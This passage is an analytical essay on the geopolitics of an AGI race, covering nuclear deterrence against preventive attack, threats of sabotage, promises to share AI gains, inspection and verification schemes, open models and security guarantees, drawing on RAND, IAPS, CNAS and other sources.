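The case for a preventive attack is much weaker if nuclear deterrence survives. James Fearon, who developed the bargaining model of war, thinks it will, and gives his reasons in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its opponent's weapons on the first attempt, with a plan it could never test. The defender could build decoys, move its missiles at random and keep its command systems off computer networks. One Russian submarine can carry up to 96 warheads, so missing a single submarine could be catastrophic. Even if AI helped the attacker find them all, it would still need a near-perfect defense against any other weapons the opponent had hidden.

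If Fearon is right, a country that falls behind would lose income and influence but would not face invasion, so it would have little reason to risk a nuclear war. But Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the same collection that a government might attack because it wrongly feared a disarming strike. Burdette and Demelash find that the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in *Import AI 430* (2025) that explaining to governments how powerful AI might become could therefore make war more likely.

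The pace of AI progress may affect whether rivals attack the leader. If AI improves too slowly, the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals, so they have little reason to attack. If it improves too fast, they may not notice until it is too late. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the think tank IAPS, a change that took months to years would fall between these extremes and would probably give China time to notice and respond. IAPS also argues that Russia has a stronger motive for sabotage than China does. Russia has little prospect of building the most advanced AI itself, so Katzke and Futerman's third exception does not apply to it.

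Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects human-level AI to add to the existing security landscape, as other technologies that are not themselves weapons have. On this view, a government may never have to choose between attacking and losing everything.

Nobody knows exactly who is ahead, and experts disagree about whether that is dangerous. In her essay for the collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from the long period in which governments can only guess at each other's progress, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is the problem because it makes companies and governments cut corners. Uncertainty can also make leaders cautious, since few would start a war over a threat that may be years away or may not exist.

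ISS African Futures argues that rivalry could make the world safer. It estimates that China is about seven months behind the United States, which it regards as near parity. The only country to use nuclear weapons did so while it had a monopoly, and the two superpowers negotiated controls once each could destroy the other. The comparison with AI is loose, because the United States had many times more warheads than the Soviet Union during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Peace probably held then because the weaker side could still do terrible damage. If the leader's AI systems improved very quickly, a country seven months behind would have no such protection from its own AI, though its nuclear weapons might still protect it.

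Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang have proposed that great powers deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* responds that stability should rest on mutual restraint and assurance rather than threats of preventive war. Such a threat needs a clear line that both sides can see, and CNAS warns that the arrival of human-level AI may be neither sudden nor observable. Mueller adds that a victim may not know who carried out a cyberattack or sabotage, which makes such attacks hard to deter by threatening to retaliate.

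### Promises to share the gains

The leader could instead offer its rivals a share of the benefits, which might cost it little. Suppose two countries each produce 100 a year, and AI raises the leader's output to 1,000. If the leader gives the follower 5 percent of that, the follower's income rises from 100 to 150, and the leader still has 950. But as in Powell's model, the follower cannot force the leader to share once the leader is that strong.

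Daily Tribune's *UNDP* (2026) describes UNDP's call for cooperation on standards, safety and open models, so that AI becomes a shared public good. The article does not explain what would hold the leading countries to such an arrangement, and the record of similar promises is not encouraging. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their income in aid, and most have never met it. Winter-Levy and Leicht report that in December 2025 the United States suspended a technology deal with Britain, one of its closest allies, over British food safety standards.

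Winter-Levy and Leicht suggest making each side need the other. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every manufacturer of advanced chips needs. The United States cannot quickly build its own, so it has a reason to keep its promises to the Netherlands. That reason lasts because ASML has to keep supplying and servicing the machines, whereas a country that sells its data once has nothing left to bargain with. This solution works only as long as the leader needs outside help, and advanced AI might design substitutes.

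Anyone can download and run an open model, and the developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. A country that uses one therefore does not have to trust a promise of continued access to it. The country would still depend on the leader for newer models and for chips. Nobody can switch off an open model that terrorists are using, either. The most capable models would be the most useful to share but also the most dangerous to release, and ISS African Futures wants to end their open release.

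Katzke and Futerman would rather have governments agree not to build superintelligence at all. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, racing alone 2, both racing 1, and holding back while the rival races 0. Each country then prefers restraint if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to hold back. Inspections can raise that confidence, and Katzke and Futerman think inspections would work because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI.

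In the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors could not tell them apart without seeing a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI recognizable, for example by using distinct hardware. Counting large data centers is probably feasible, but finding out what they are used for is much harder.

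A leader could also try to guarantee its rivals' security without sharing any technology. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia annexed Crimea twenty years later. A more believable guarantee would leave rivals able to defend themselves. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its own AI industry and defenses harder to damage instead of trying to win the race. If each country could survive falling behind for a time, it would have less reason to attack.

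The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defenses so that neither could attack without suffering retaliation. The United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was too weak to do much about it. Russia still had enough missiles to overwhelm any American defense, and it has relied on them ever since.
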